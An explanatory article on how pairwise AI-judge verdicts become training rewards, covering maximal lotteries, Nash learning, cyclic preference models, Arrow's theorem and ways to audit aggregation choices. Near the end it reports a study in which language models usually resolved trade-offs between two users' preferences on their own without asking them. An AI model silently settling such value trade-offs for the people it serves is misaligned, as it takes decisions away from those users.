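A developer can derive the proportions from the votes instead of leaving them to habit. In a game where two players each choose a response, the winner scores the difference in vote share between the two responses. A player who always chooses A loses heavily to one who chooses C, but a player can instead choose at random with fixed probabilities. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities that no opponent can beat on average, known in game theory as a Nash equilibrium. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that one always exists and that a computer can find it quickly.

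Take the loop of A, B and C, where A beats B by a margin of 0.64, B beats C by 0.24 and C beats A by 0.84. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of choosing each. The lottery has to break even against every response:

against A: 0.84c − 0.64b = 0

against B: 0.64a − 0.24c = 0

against C: 0.24b − 0.84a = 0

The solution gives A a probability of 14%, B 49% and C 37%. Each response's probability is proportional to the margin of the contest between the other two. B gets the highest probability because the contest between A and C is the most lopsided, even though B's only win is the narrowest of the three.

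If C beat A unanimously instead of with 92% of the votes, C's probability would fall from 37% to 34% and B's would rise to 53%. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, list this as a general defect of maximal lotteries, which violate monotonicity, the condition that an option should never become less likely by doing better.

Adding D changes the lottery more. D beats the lottery over A, B and C with 50.5% of the votes, so that lottery is no longer an equilibrium. The new equilibrium gives D 55%, C 25%, A 20% and B nothing. That narrow win by a similar response takes B from the most likely answer to one that is never chosen. With bare verdicts, the lottery instead gives A, B and C a third each and D nothing.

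Khalaf and colleagues show that small changes in who votes can have the same effect. In their example, English speakers rank three models in the order 1, 2, 3, while among Spanish speakers model 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1. Every contest within a group has a margin of 0.6. If 51% of the voters are English speakers, model 1 beats both others and the lottery always picks it. If 49% are, the lottery picks model 1 and model 3 with probability 49.5% each, and model 2 with probability 1%.

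One remedy, the robust lottery, maximises the worst result over a range of plausible voter mixes. In a test on votes from the LMArena leaderboard, split by the language of the prompt, the ordinary lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which left a large gap in some languages. The robust lottery spread its probability over four models. However, it protects only the groups that the developer chooses to include.

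### Training a model to play the game

A language model already chooses its answers at random, so training can try to make its probabilities match the lottery. The best-known approach, *Nash learning from human feedback*, replaces the score for a single response with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts how likely a person is to prefer one to the other. The original paper, *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), describes a training step that compares the model's response with an opponent's. The reward is the predicted probability that the model's response is preferred, minus one half. A developer can also skip the preference model and have a judge compare the responses directly.

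The opponent is often the current model itself. In the self-play version that Huang and colleagues build on, each round updates the probability of a response y as follows:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(η × W(y))

Here η sets the step size, and W(y) is y's Borda score with the current model's answers as opponents. So for a single round, Nash learning can use the same reward as vote counting. The cycle remains because the opponents change between rounds. If the model mostly gives A, C has the highest score and becomes more common. Once C is common, B scores highest, and once B is common, A does.

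A pipeline that compares fresh responses and rewards their average vote share is therefore closer to Nash learning than it may seem. If developers fit a reward model once and never update it, it gets no feedback from comparisons of new responses, so training keeps pushing towards the same response.

The standard convergence guarantee applies to the average of all the models from all the rounds. The latest model may still be circling.

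Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the equilibrium Nash learning aims for is the maximal lottery, provided that indifferent people pick a side at random. They also trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 simulated comparisons. When the preferences of three equal groups of voters formed a loop, self-play produced each colour about 33% of the time. Ordinary training with a reward model produced green every time, though no colour had more support than another. In the earlier five-voter example, self-play settled on blue, the majority's choice, while ordinary training settled on red.

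The test with the loop had equal margins, so the correct lottery gives each option a one-third chance. It doesn't show whether training would find unequal proportions, such as 14%, 49% and 37%. The test also involved a choice between only three words, so the result may not hold for choices between itineraries.

### Preference models that can represent a loop

A preference model that reads two responses at once has to run separately for every pair. General preference models avoid this by reading each response once and turning it into a list of numbers, or vector. A fixed formula turns any two vectors into log-odds. With two numbers per response, this formula is the same as the rank-two formula behind CloseSort, except for the sign. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proves that vectors of up to 2k numbers can represent any table of log-odds for k responses, including tables with loops. *General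 Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the models fix every vector's length at 1 and learn a separate scale for each prompt.

With two numbers, each response is a point on a circle, and it beats every response less than half a turn behind it. Three points spaced evenly around the circle form a loop. No fourth point can beat all three, because those three would have to lie within the same half circle, where points have a clear order. The model can therefore represent a loop or a clear ranking, but not a good response that beats three weaker ones in a loop.

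Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that longer vectors only postpone the difficulty: for any fixed length, some loop leaves no room for a response that beats all its members. Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, adds an ordinary score to the vectors:

log-odds of i over j = r(i) − r(j) + cyclic part

A high enough score r lets a response beat everything in a loop, whatever the cyclic part does.

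For a finite group, HodgeRank on log-odds makes the same kind of split. C's win over A has log-odds of 2.5, with 0.4 from the scores and 2.1 from the loop. B's narrow win over C has log-odds of 0.5, with −0.55 from the scores, which favour C, and +1.05 from the loop.

In one test, responses were labelled so that one beat three others, and those three beat each other in a loop. The models first learned which response was best and reached about 75% accuracy, the score expected from getting the best response's three comparisons right and guessing the other three. They then learned the loop. The hybrid model completed the first stage faster than the general preference model and ended with higher accuracy.

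The gains on real preferences are small. Huang and colleagues trained each kind of model on about 80,000 comparisons and tested it on RewardBench 2.

| Preference model | Built on Gemma-2B-it | Built on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| General preference model, better version | 56.4% | 70.1% |
| Hybrid, better version | 57.6% | 71.0% |

The paper highlights the category with several equally good answers, where the hybrid leads the best alternative by about one percentage point on both base models. The scores in that category are consistent with a test of 102 questions, so each lead is a single question. Some design choices also look unimportant. The highest average of all, 71.3%, came from a Llama version without the fixed vector length that the theory relies on.

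The ranking and the cyclic part are not fully separated either. The theory requires the vectors to average to zero, but in one trained model they averaged (0.13, −0.51), and Huang and colleagues accept that the cyclic part may include some of the ranking. A developer therefore can't use the size of the cyclic part to measure disagreement.

### How much of the gain comes from the loop?

Huang and colleagues then used these preference models to train language models by self-play. With the Gemma-based preference model, the hybrid method scored 46.8% on Arena-Hard after three rounds, compared with 40.9% for Bradley–Terry and 42.1% for the general preference model. In a separate run with the larger Gemma-2-9B-it, the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2.0 score rose from 38.4% before training to 48.8% with Bradley–Terry and a peak of 52.2% with the hybrid. Bradley–Terry, which cannot represent cycles,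 therefore achieved about three quarters as much improvement as the hybrid.

The hybrid runs also changed the weights of the two parts from round to round. In round t, the ranking part had weight 1 + λ/√t and the cyclic part had weight 1 − λ/√t, with λ = 1 in the main experiments.

| Round | Weight of the ranking | Weight of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.42 |

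If t counts the three training rounds, the first round ignored cycles and the last gave them only about a quarter as much weight as the ranking. The best scores therefore came from a hybrid method that can represent cycles but gave them little weight. When the ranking and cycles had fixed, equal weights, the hybrid scored 1.75 points lower on AlpacaEval in the smaller experiment. But equal weights did better on the conversation benchmark MT-Bench in one comparison with the Llama-based model (8.42 to 8.14).

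### Randomness and the penalty for change

A lottery splits the vote evenly on average, but each user sees only one answer. Under the lottery for the four responses, a fifth of users would get A, even though C wins 92% of the votes against A. People who ask the same question also get different answers, which may be welcome for an itinerary but much less so for advice on a tax return.

The guarantee holds only if the deployed model gives responses in the proportions it learned, but many applications turn the randomness down so that the model gives its most probable answer. The lottery for the four responses would then always pick D, even though A beats D with 69% of the votes.

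Regularisation, the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point during training, creates a further difficulty. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) includes this penalty in the game, so each player's payoff is its vote share minus λ times its distance from a reference model. The game has a single equilibrium, which is generally not the maximal lottery. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this equilibrium as a quantal response equilibrium, in which players favour better options without choosing them every time.

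Two answers are enough to see the effect. Suppose 60% of people prefer the first. The maximal lottery always gives that answer, but with the penalty the equilibrium is

odds of the first answer = its odds under the reference model × e^(0.1/λ)

where 0.1 is the majority's lead over an even split. If λ is 0.1 and the reference model gives both answers equally often, the trained model gives the majority's answer 73% of the time. If the reference model gave it only 20% of the time, the trained model gives it 40% of the time, so the minority's answer remains the usual one. At λ = 0.01, the majority gets more than 99% in both cases. A developer probably chooses λ to keep training stable, but it also sets how much the majority's preference counts against the model's earlier habits.

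### What becomes of the losing side

Each alternative still determines what happens to the people who lose a disagreement. The table compares a 60–40 split over two answers with a cycle in which three equal groups each have a different favourite. Its last row is random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and gives that person's favourite answer.

| Approach | 60–40 split | Loop of three equal groups |
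|---|---|---|
| Filter out loops | The majority's verdict stays in the data | Some or all of the verdicts disappear |
| Uncovered set | Only the majority's answer wins | All three answers tie |
| Maximal lottery | The majority's answer every time | Each answer a third of the time |
| Random dictatorship | Each answer in proportion, 60% and 40% | Each answer a third of the time |

Kim and colleagues object to both ordinary training and Nash learning because, without regularisation, any majority, however small, gets everything. They prefer proportional results, but they prove that no method can compute random dictatorship from pairwise comparisons alone, because two populations with different favourites can produce identical vote shares. Their method identifies which divisions of favourites are consistent with the comparisons and guarantees each group at least some representation.

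Under a maximal lottery, a group with a third of the votes sometimes gets its favourite answer when the majorities form a cycle, but a group with 40% never gets its favourite when there is no cycle.

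## Is the choice of method a value judgment?

Whether the choice of method is a value judgment depends mainly on why the verdicts conflict. If a judge contradicts itself about a fact, developers can test which method gives the correct answer most often. If several judges have different preferences, there is no correct answer to test against, and the method determines how much each judge's preference counts.

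### The argument that it is

Halpern and colleagues object to treating annotators' conflicts as noise. They argue that when annotators hold different values, fitting a reward not only estimates their preferences but also combines them into one, which sets trade-offs between those values and obscures how they are made. An and Du (2026) make the same point about training losses in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a survey of voting rules and other mechanisms that computers learn from data. They call alignment pipelines "not value-neutral", because every loss that trains on preferences acts as a rule for collective decisions.

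Nobody can avoid the choice by finding a method with every reasonable property. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved this in 1951 for two or more voters who each rank three or more options. No method can turn every possible set of their rankings into a single ranking and also meet all of these conditions:

- **Unanimity:** if every voter prefers A to B, the final ranking puts A above B.
- **Independence:** the final order of A and B depends only on how each voter ranks A against B.
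- **No dictator:** there is no voter whose preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.

A case with three voters shows why. Suppose the method treats all voters alike and all responses alike. By independence, every two-to-one split must then have the same kind of result. If the majority always wins, Condorcet's example gives a loop instead of a ranking, and if the minority always wins, it gives the same loop in reverse. The only other possibility is that every such split is a tie. But suppose two voters rank the responses A, B, C and the third ranks them C, A, B. Then A ties with C and C ties with B, so A must tie with B, even though all three voters prefer A to B. Arrow's full theorem also covers methods that treat voters or responses unequally.

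The ranking methods in the earlier sections all fail independence, so adding green could reverse red and blue under Borda, and copies of a weak response could reverse two others under Copeland and Kemeny. An and Du compare ten training objectives and mark all ten as failing independence. The theorem does not apply to a maximal lottery, because it returns probabilities instead of a ranking. A pipeline that relies on one judge's score for each response keeps independence, but it makes that judge the dictator.

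Arrow's theorem shows that developers have to give something up, but not that all methods are equally good. It also applies only imperfectly to training. An and Du cite Dai and Fleisig, who caution that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can write endlessly many responses and changes during training. An and Du therefore treat the theorem as a warning, not as a proof about training.

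The methods favour different responses. According to Halpern and colleagues, Borda rewards broadly acceptable responses and marks down polarising ones, and a standard criticism is that this helps bland answers. In the colour example, Borda lets two people's strong dislike of blue outweigh three people's first choice, and Copeland does the opposite. The five people's rankings are the same in both cases, so whoever picks the method decides which of those preferences matters more.

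### If cycles are measurement errors

Liu, Zhang and colleagues treat cycles as errors about a true order. On this view, the choice of method is a statistical question, and the best method is the one that recovers that order most accurately. They write in their impact statement that none of the work's potential societal consequences needs highlighting, which makes sense if the method only removes noise.

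The choice of method is not a value judgment when one judge contradicts itself on a factual question. Suppose a prompt asks when the great Lisbon earthquake happened, three answers give different years, and the judge's rankings of which is closest form a loop. At least one ranking is wrong, and correcting it overrides nobody's legitimate preference. A developer can compare methods by counting how often each ranks the best response first on a few thousand questions with known answers.

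Even then, the developer has to decide whether to aim for the most likely order or for the response most likely to be best, which may not come first in that order. If the answers concern drug doses, ranking a dangerous answer first is also worse than ranking a vague one first. But these choices are about how much different errors matter, and anyone can use the known answers to check how many errors each method makes.

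The reply is much weaker when panel members disagree about values. Ge and colleagues accept the statistical approach when people are estimating a common truth, but argue that alignment questions often involve legitimate differences in values or priorities.

Suppose nine judges compare a frank answer with a gentle one, and five prefer the frank one. If both answers were equally likely to be better beforehand, Condorcet's model, with its error rate fitted to these votes, gives odds of 1.25 to 1 that the frank answer is truly better. If 900 judges split in the same proportion, the odds rise to 1.25¹⁰⁰, or about five billion to one. The model then implies that the 400 judges who preferred the gentle answer are almost certainly mistaken, even though the larger panel is just as divided as the smaller one.

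Weighting judges by reliability can make this worse. *Who can we trust?* (2026) uses several language models as judges and estimates how reliable each one's comparisons are. This helps if some judges are error-prone. But when there are no known answers, reliability has to be estimated from the verdicts themselves, for example from how often a judge agrees with the rest. A judge whose verdicts consistently reflect a minority view could then lose influence because of that view.

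Liu, Zhang and colleagues suggest several ways to detect genuine cycles, including using a panel of judges and searching for the same rock-paper-scissors pattern across many samples. Either would help separate stable disagreement from random error, but a developer would still have to decide what to do about the disagreement.

### Can total satisfaction replace the true order?

A developer could try to save the statistical approach by having it aim for the response that gives people the most satisfaction on average, rather than for a true order. Halpern and colleagues describe a measure called distortion for comparing methods by this standard. It is the highest average satisfaction available divided by the average the method achieves, in the worst case consistent with the votes, so a perfect score is 1.

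The theorems of Gölz and colleagues assume that satisfaction runs from 0 to 1 and that each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with η measuring how sharply those choices respond to differences in satisfaction. When η is large, a maximal lottery is better than choosing the Borda winner by the standard of worst-case distortion, because its distortion is at most about η/2, while Borda's is at least about η. No method can do better than η/2 when each person contributes only one comparison.

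Choosing the standard is still a value judgment, however. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a satisfaction of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, but multiplying people's satisfaction together favors the even response, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. A developer who cares about the worst-off person would also choose the even response.

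Pairwise votes may not contain enough information to apply such a standard. If each person makes only one comparison, the votes look the same whether people are indifferent or evenly split between passionate camps. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough to distinguish these cases under mild assumptions. With the second comparison, developers could choose among more goals, but they would still have to choose one.

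### One judge with several criteria

Most AI feedback falls between a factual question and a vote by a divided panel, because a single judge weighs several criteria. Huang, Li and colleagues built preference cycles from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates four responses to each prompt on qualities such as helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. They chose three responses so that A beat B on one quality, B beat C on another, and C beat A on a third. If a method breaks the cycle by discarding the honesty comparison, honesty counts for less on that prompt. The researchers picked the quality for each comparison, so their cycles show that real ratings can form a loop, but not how often a judge produces one.

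The five weighted criteria in Liu, Zhang and colleagues' main prompt make the problem concrete. Suppose the judge prefers whichever response is ahead on criteria with more total weight, and ranks three responses like this:

| Criteria | Total weight | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ambiguity | 40% | A | B | C |
| Format | 25% | B | C | A |
| Clarity, engagement | 35% | C | A | B |

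A beats B with 75% of the weight, B beats C with 65%, and C beats A with 60%. If the judge outputs these percentages, Kemeny ranking and Borda both put A first. If it outputs only the winner of each pair, the three responses are tied, and an arbitrary tie-break can put B first, even though B ranks first only on format. In that case, the weights in the prompt don't affect which response wins.

The same prompt also tells the judge to pick the more accurate response, regardless of other factors, when only one response has significant factual errors. A judge that sees two answers at a time may consider errors significant only when the other answer is much more accurate. Suppose A is accurate but dull, B has a small error and is livelier, and C has several errors and is the liveliest. The judge prefers B to A and C to B because each gap in accuracy is small, but it prefers A to C because that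 gap is large. This loop follows from a reasonable reading of the instructions, and breaking it means deciding how much accuracy to give up for liveliness.

Developers can make that decision openly by asking the judge to score each criterion separately and adding up the scores with fixed weights. Preferences based on these totals cannot form a cycle. The weights would still be a value judgment, but people could read them and object to them. However, developers would lose the main benefit of pairwise comparison, which is that it tends to pick up fine differences that separate scores miss.

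### Is the effect too small to matter?

Another reply is that values are involved, but the choice of method changes too little to worry about. This reply has some merit. Current judges produce cycles in only 5 to 9% of four-response groups, and many of these cycles depend on fairly small features of the data. When Liu, Chen and Yan replaced each of their 1,249 cyclic judge profiles with its rank-two approximation, only 103 still had a cycle, even though the approximation kept 84% of the squared log-odds.

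Even when cycles are rare, some choices of method still matter. Borda, and Rank Centrality applied to vote shares, can produce a ranking that differs from the majority order even when there are no cycles, and methods that produce the same ranking can still put different gaps between the rewards.

Strong training can also turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues describe, the trained model's probability for a response is proportional to

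original probability × e^(β × reward)

where β sets how strongly training follows the reward. In the running example, the fitted Bradley–Terry scores put C ahead of A by only about 0.06. If β is 1, training raises the odds of C against A by about 6%. If β is 50, it multiplies them by about 20.

It also matters whether the differences consistently favor one kind of answer. An arbitrary tie-break mostly adds noise, but a method that always gives more credit to compromise answers shifts the model toward them. A developer should worry more about a small, consistent bias than about frequent random changes.

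Random changes can still be harmful. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) studied language models that rank homeless households for housing services and emergency patients for treatment. If the model's comparisons contain many loops, a person's place in the queue depends on how the software happens to resolve them. They consider this a failure of fair procedure that becomes morally significant when one system makes decisions at scale, and say it can persist even if the system passes standard tests for group fairness. Training ranks answers, not people, so moving an answer down the ranking doesn't deny anyone housing or treatment. The comparison fits the finished model better, because one set of rewards shapes the answers that all its users get.

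The published training runs cannot settle how large the effect on values is, because their benchmarks did not measure values.

### Is the choice hidden?

Whether the choice of method is hidden needs separate evidence, because a developer can disclose a value judgment or keep a purely technical choice secret. Liu, Zhang and colleagues name Kimi K2 and Nemotron 3 as leading models whose training uses pairwise AI feedback. The published accounts of the two models differ in how much they explain.

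NVIDIA's report on Nemotron 3 Nano discloses the method. It describes the ring of comparisons, the judge's scoring scales and how the scores become rewards, so readers can see that the pipeline rewards average scores and not the number of wins.

Kimi's page about Kimi K2 describes a system in which the model acts as its own critic on tasks without a checkable answer, giving feedback based on rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. According to *Kimi K2*, aakashkumarnain's summary of the technical report, the critic ranks all the responses by comparing them in pairs against several sets of rubrics, some written by human annotators. Neither source explains how the pairwise results become a ranking or what happens when they form a loop.

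A paper can fully disclose its method in little space. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026), about an entry in a machine-translation competition, names Copeland's method and traces the idea to the thirteenth-century writer Ramon Llull. It also gives the formula, which scores each candidate by adding 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie.

*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), which uses a judge to choose among a model's solutions, also states how it handles inconsistent verdicts. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and if the two verdicts conflict, the program picks the winner at random. Knowing this helps readers interpret the cycles, because random picks alone can create them. If the verdicts conflict for every pair among three equally good solutions, the random picks will form a cycle a quarter of the time.

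People may not recognise a formula's effects even when it is published. A report might mention in one line that the developers reduced several votes to a majority label. Few readers would notice that this replaces Borda with Copeland and can move a response from first place to joint last, as it did with C. The developers may not notice either, in which case the choice is unexamined rather than hidden.

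### Who gets to choose?

An and Du list who chooses these rules, and how others can contest the choice, among the field's open problems. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Yuxuan Du, 2026) studies a version of this problem in which a language model recommends one option to two users with different tastes. It tests what models do when the users' ratings alone do not determine the answer, though it studies models that are already trained, not the training process, and involves no preference cycles.

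Each case had five options and two possible rules. One picks the option with the highest total rating, and the other picks the option whose lower rating is highest, so that neither user is very unhappy. Here is one of the cases:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second user | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lower rating | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

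The highest total picks C, which the first user rates 1 out of 10. The highest lower rating picks D.

Du built 1,000 cases from random ratings and another 1,000 from real film ratings. The two rules picked different options in 600 cases from each set. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus each answered every case under three versions of the instructions, giving 18,000 responses. The first version only asked for a recommendation. The second told the model not to decide how to trade off the two users' preferences, and to consult the user if reasonable approaches led to different choices. The third let the model choose an approach and asked it to explain briefly.

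When the rules disagreed and the models had no instruction about who should choose, they recommended a single option in 93 to 98% of cases. When users kept the decision, the models recommended a single option in less than 0.1% of these cases, and nearly always showed which rule led to which option and asked the user to decide. When users handed over the decision, the models always recommended a single option.

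The near-zero rate mostly shows that models follow an explicit instruction to ask. Their default behavior is more informative, because they usually settled the trade-off without asking anyone.

When the models could choose a rule, they did not all choose the same one. This table shows the share of recommendations that went to the option with the highest total rating. Nearly all the others went to the option whose lower rating was highest.

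| Model | Random ratings, no instruction | Random ratings, model chooses | Film ratings, no instruction | Film ratings, model chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 52.8% | 26.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 81.0% | 60.9% | 86.0% |

When Du told the models which rule to use, they picked the right option in all 1,500 tests, so lack of ability does not explain the differences. The choices were not fixed policies either, because repeating the same prompt changed the selected option in 8 to 20% of cases, depending on the model.

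The study covers only two users with numerical ratings, and Du's analysis treats a 7 from one user as equal to a 7 from the other. Real groups argue, change their minds and describe their wishes in words. A user in this setting can at least tell the model to ask first, but developers who turn pairwise verdicts into training rewards choose the rule before anyone uses the model.

### How to audit the choice

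A developer can find out how much the method matters in a particular pipeline before training anything:

1. Store every raw verdict, including repeated votes, ties, both presentation orders and the order in which the program listed the responses.
2. Compute the rewards from those verdicts with the pipeline's own method and with several others, such as Copeland, Borda, Kemeny with strengths and Rank Centrality.
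3. Count the groups in which the top response changes, and the responses whose group-relative advantage changes sign.
4. Run the pipeline's own method again with the responses listed in random order, and once more with fresh verdicts from the judge.
5. Compare the responses that gain under each method with those that lose.
6. Publish the results together with the rule and its tie-breaking.

In the running example, C's advantage is −1.0 when the pipeline counts wins and +1.2 when it uses Borda scores, so the choice of method determines whether training discourages or reinforces C.

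The reruns in step 4 provide a baseline. If shuffling the list changes 5% of the winners, those changes come from the tie-break. If fresh verdicts change 15% of the winners and a different method changes only 4%, the judge's randomness is a bigger problem than the method. If a different method changes more winners than fresh verdicts do, the developer should be able to defend the choice of method.

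Pokharel and colleagues recommend a quick check of the verdicts themselves, the coefficient of consistency:

1 − (loops of three in the tournament) / (the most loops of three possible)

A score of 1 means there are no loops. The four responses in the running example contain two loops of three, the maximum for four responses, so they score 0. The earlier group of eight, in which C beats the favourite and loses to everyone else, contains 6 of a possible 20 loops and scores 0.7. Yet C's place in that group ranges from last to first, depending on the method and whether it uses strengths, so changed winners still need to be counted even when the score is fairly high.

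The coefficient also cannot detect consistent bias in a judge, and it poorly predicts whether another run would produce the same ranking. On the housing and emergency data, Llama's verdicts were the most consistent of the three models tested, but Qwen's rankings changed least between runs. Pokharel and colleagues advise measuring both the consistency of verdicts and the stability of rankings across runs.

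Pipelines that compare only some of the pairs need extra data. In a ring of 16 responses, no three have all been compared with one another, so the developer cannot calculate the coefficient, and most of the other methods have little data to use. The developer would have to collect all 120 comparisons for each prompt in a sample.

A sample of 2,000 groups is reasonable. If a different method changes the winner in 7% of them, the margin of error is about one percentage point, and there are 140 pairs of old and new winners to examine. People who don't know which method picked which response can label each pair for length, hedging, refusals and political slant. If the new winner is longer in 60% of the 140 pairs, the margin of error is about eight points, which is small enough to distinguish the result from an even split. Detecting a much weaker lean would require a larger sample.

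The published description can be a few sentences long. A developer might write that the judge compared every pair in both orders, that conflicting verdicts counted as half a win for each side, that the reward was the share of contests won, and that Kemeny ranking would have changed the winner in 4% of groups. If the method finds several equally good rankings, the developer can give each response its average place across them. In a simple cycle of three, all the responses then get the same reward, and the order in which the program listed them no longer affects the result.
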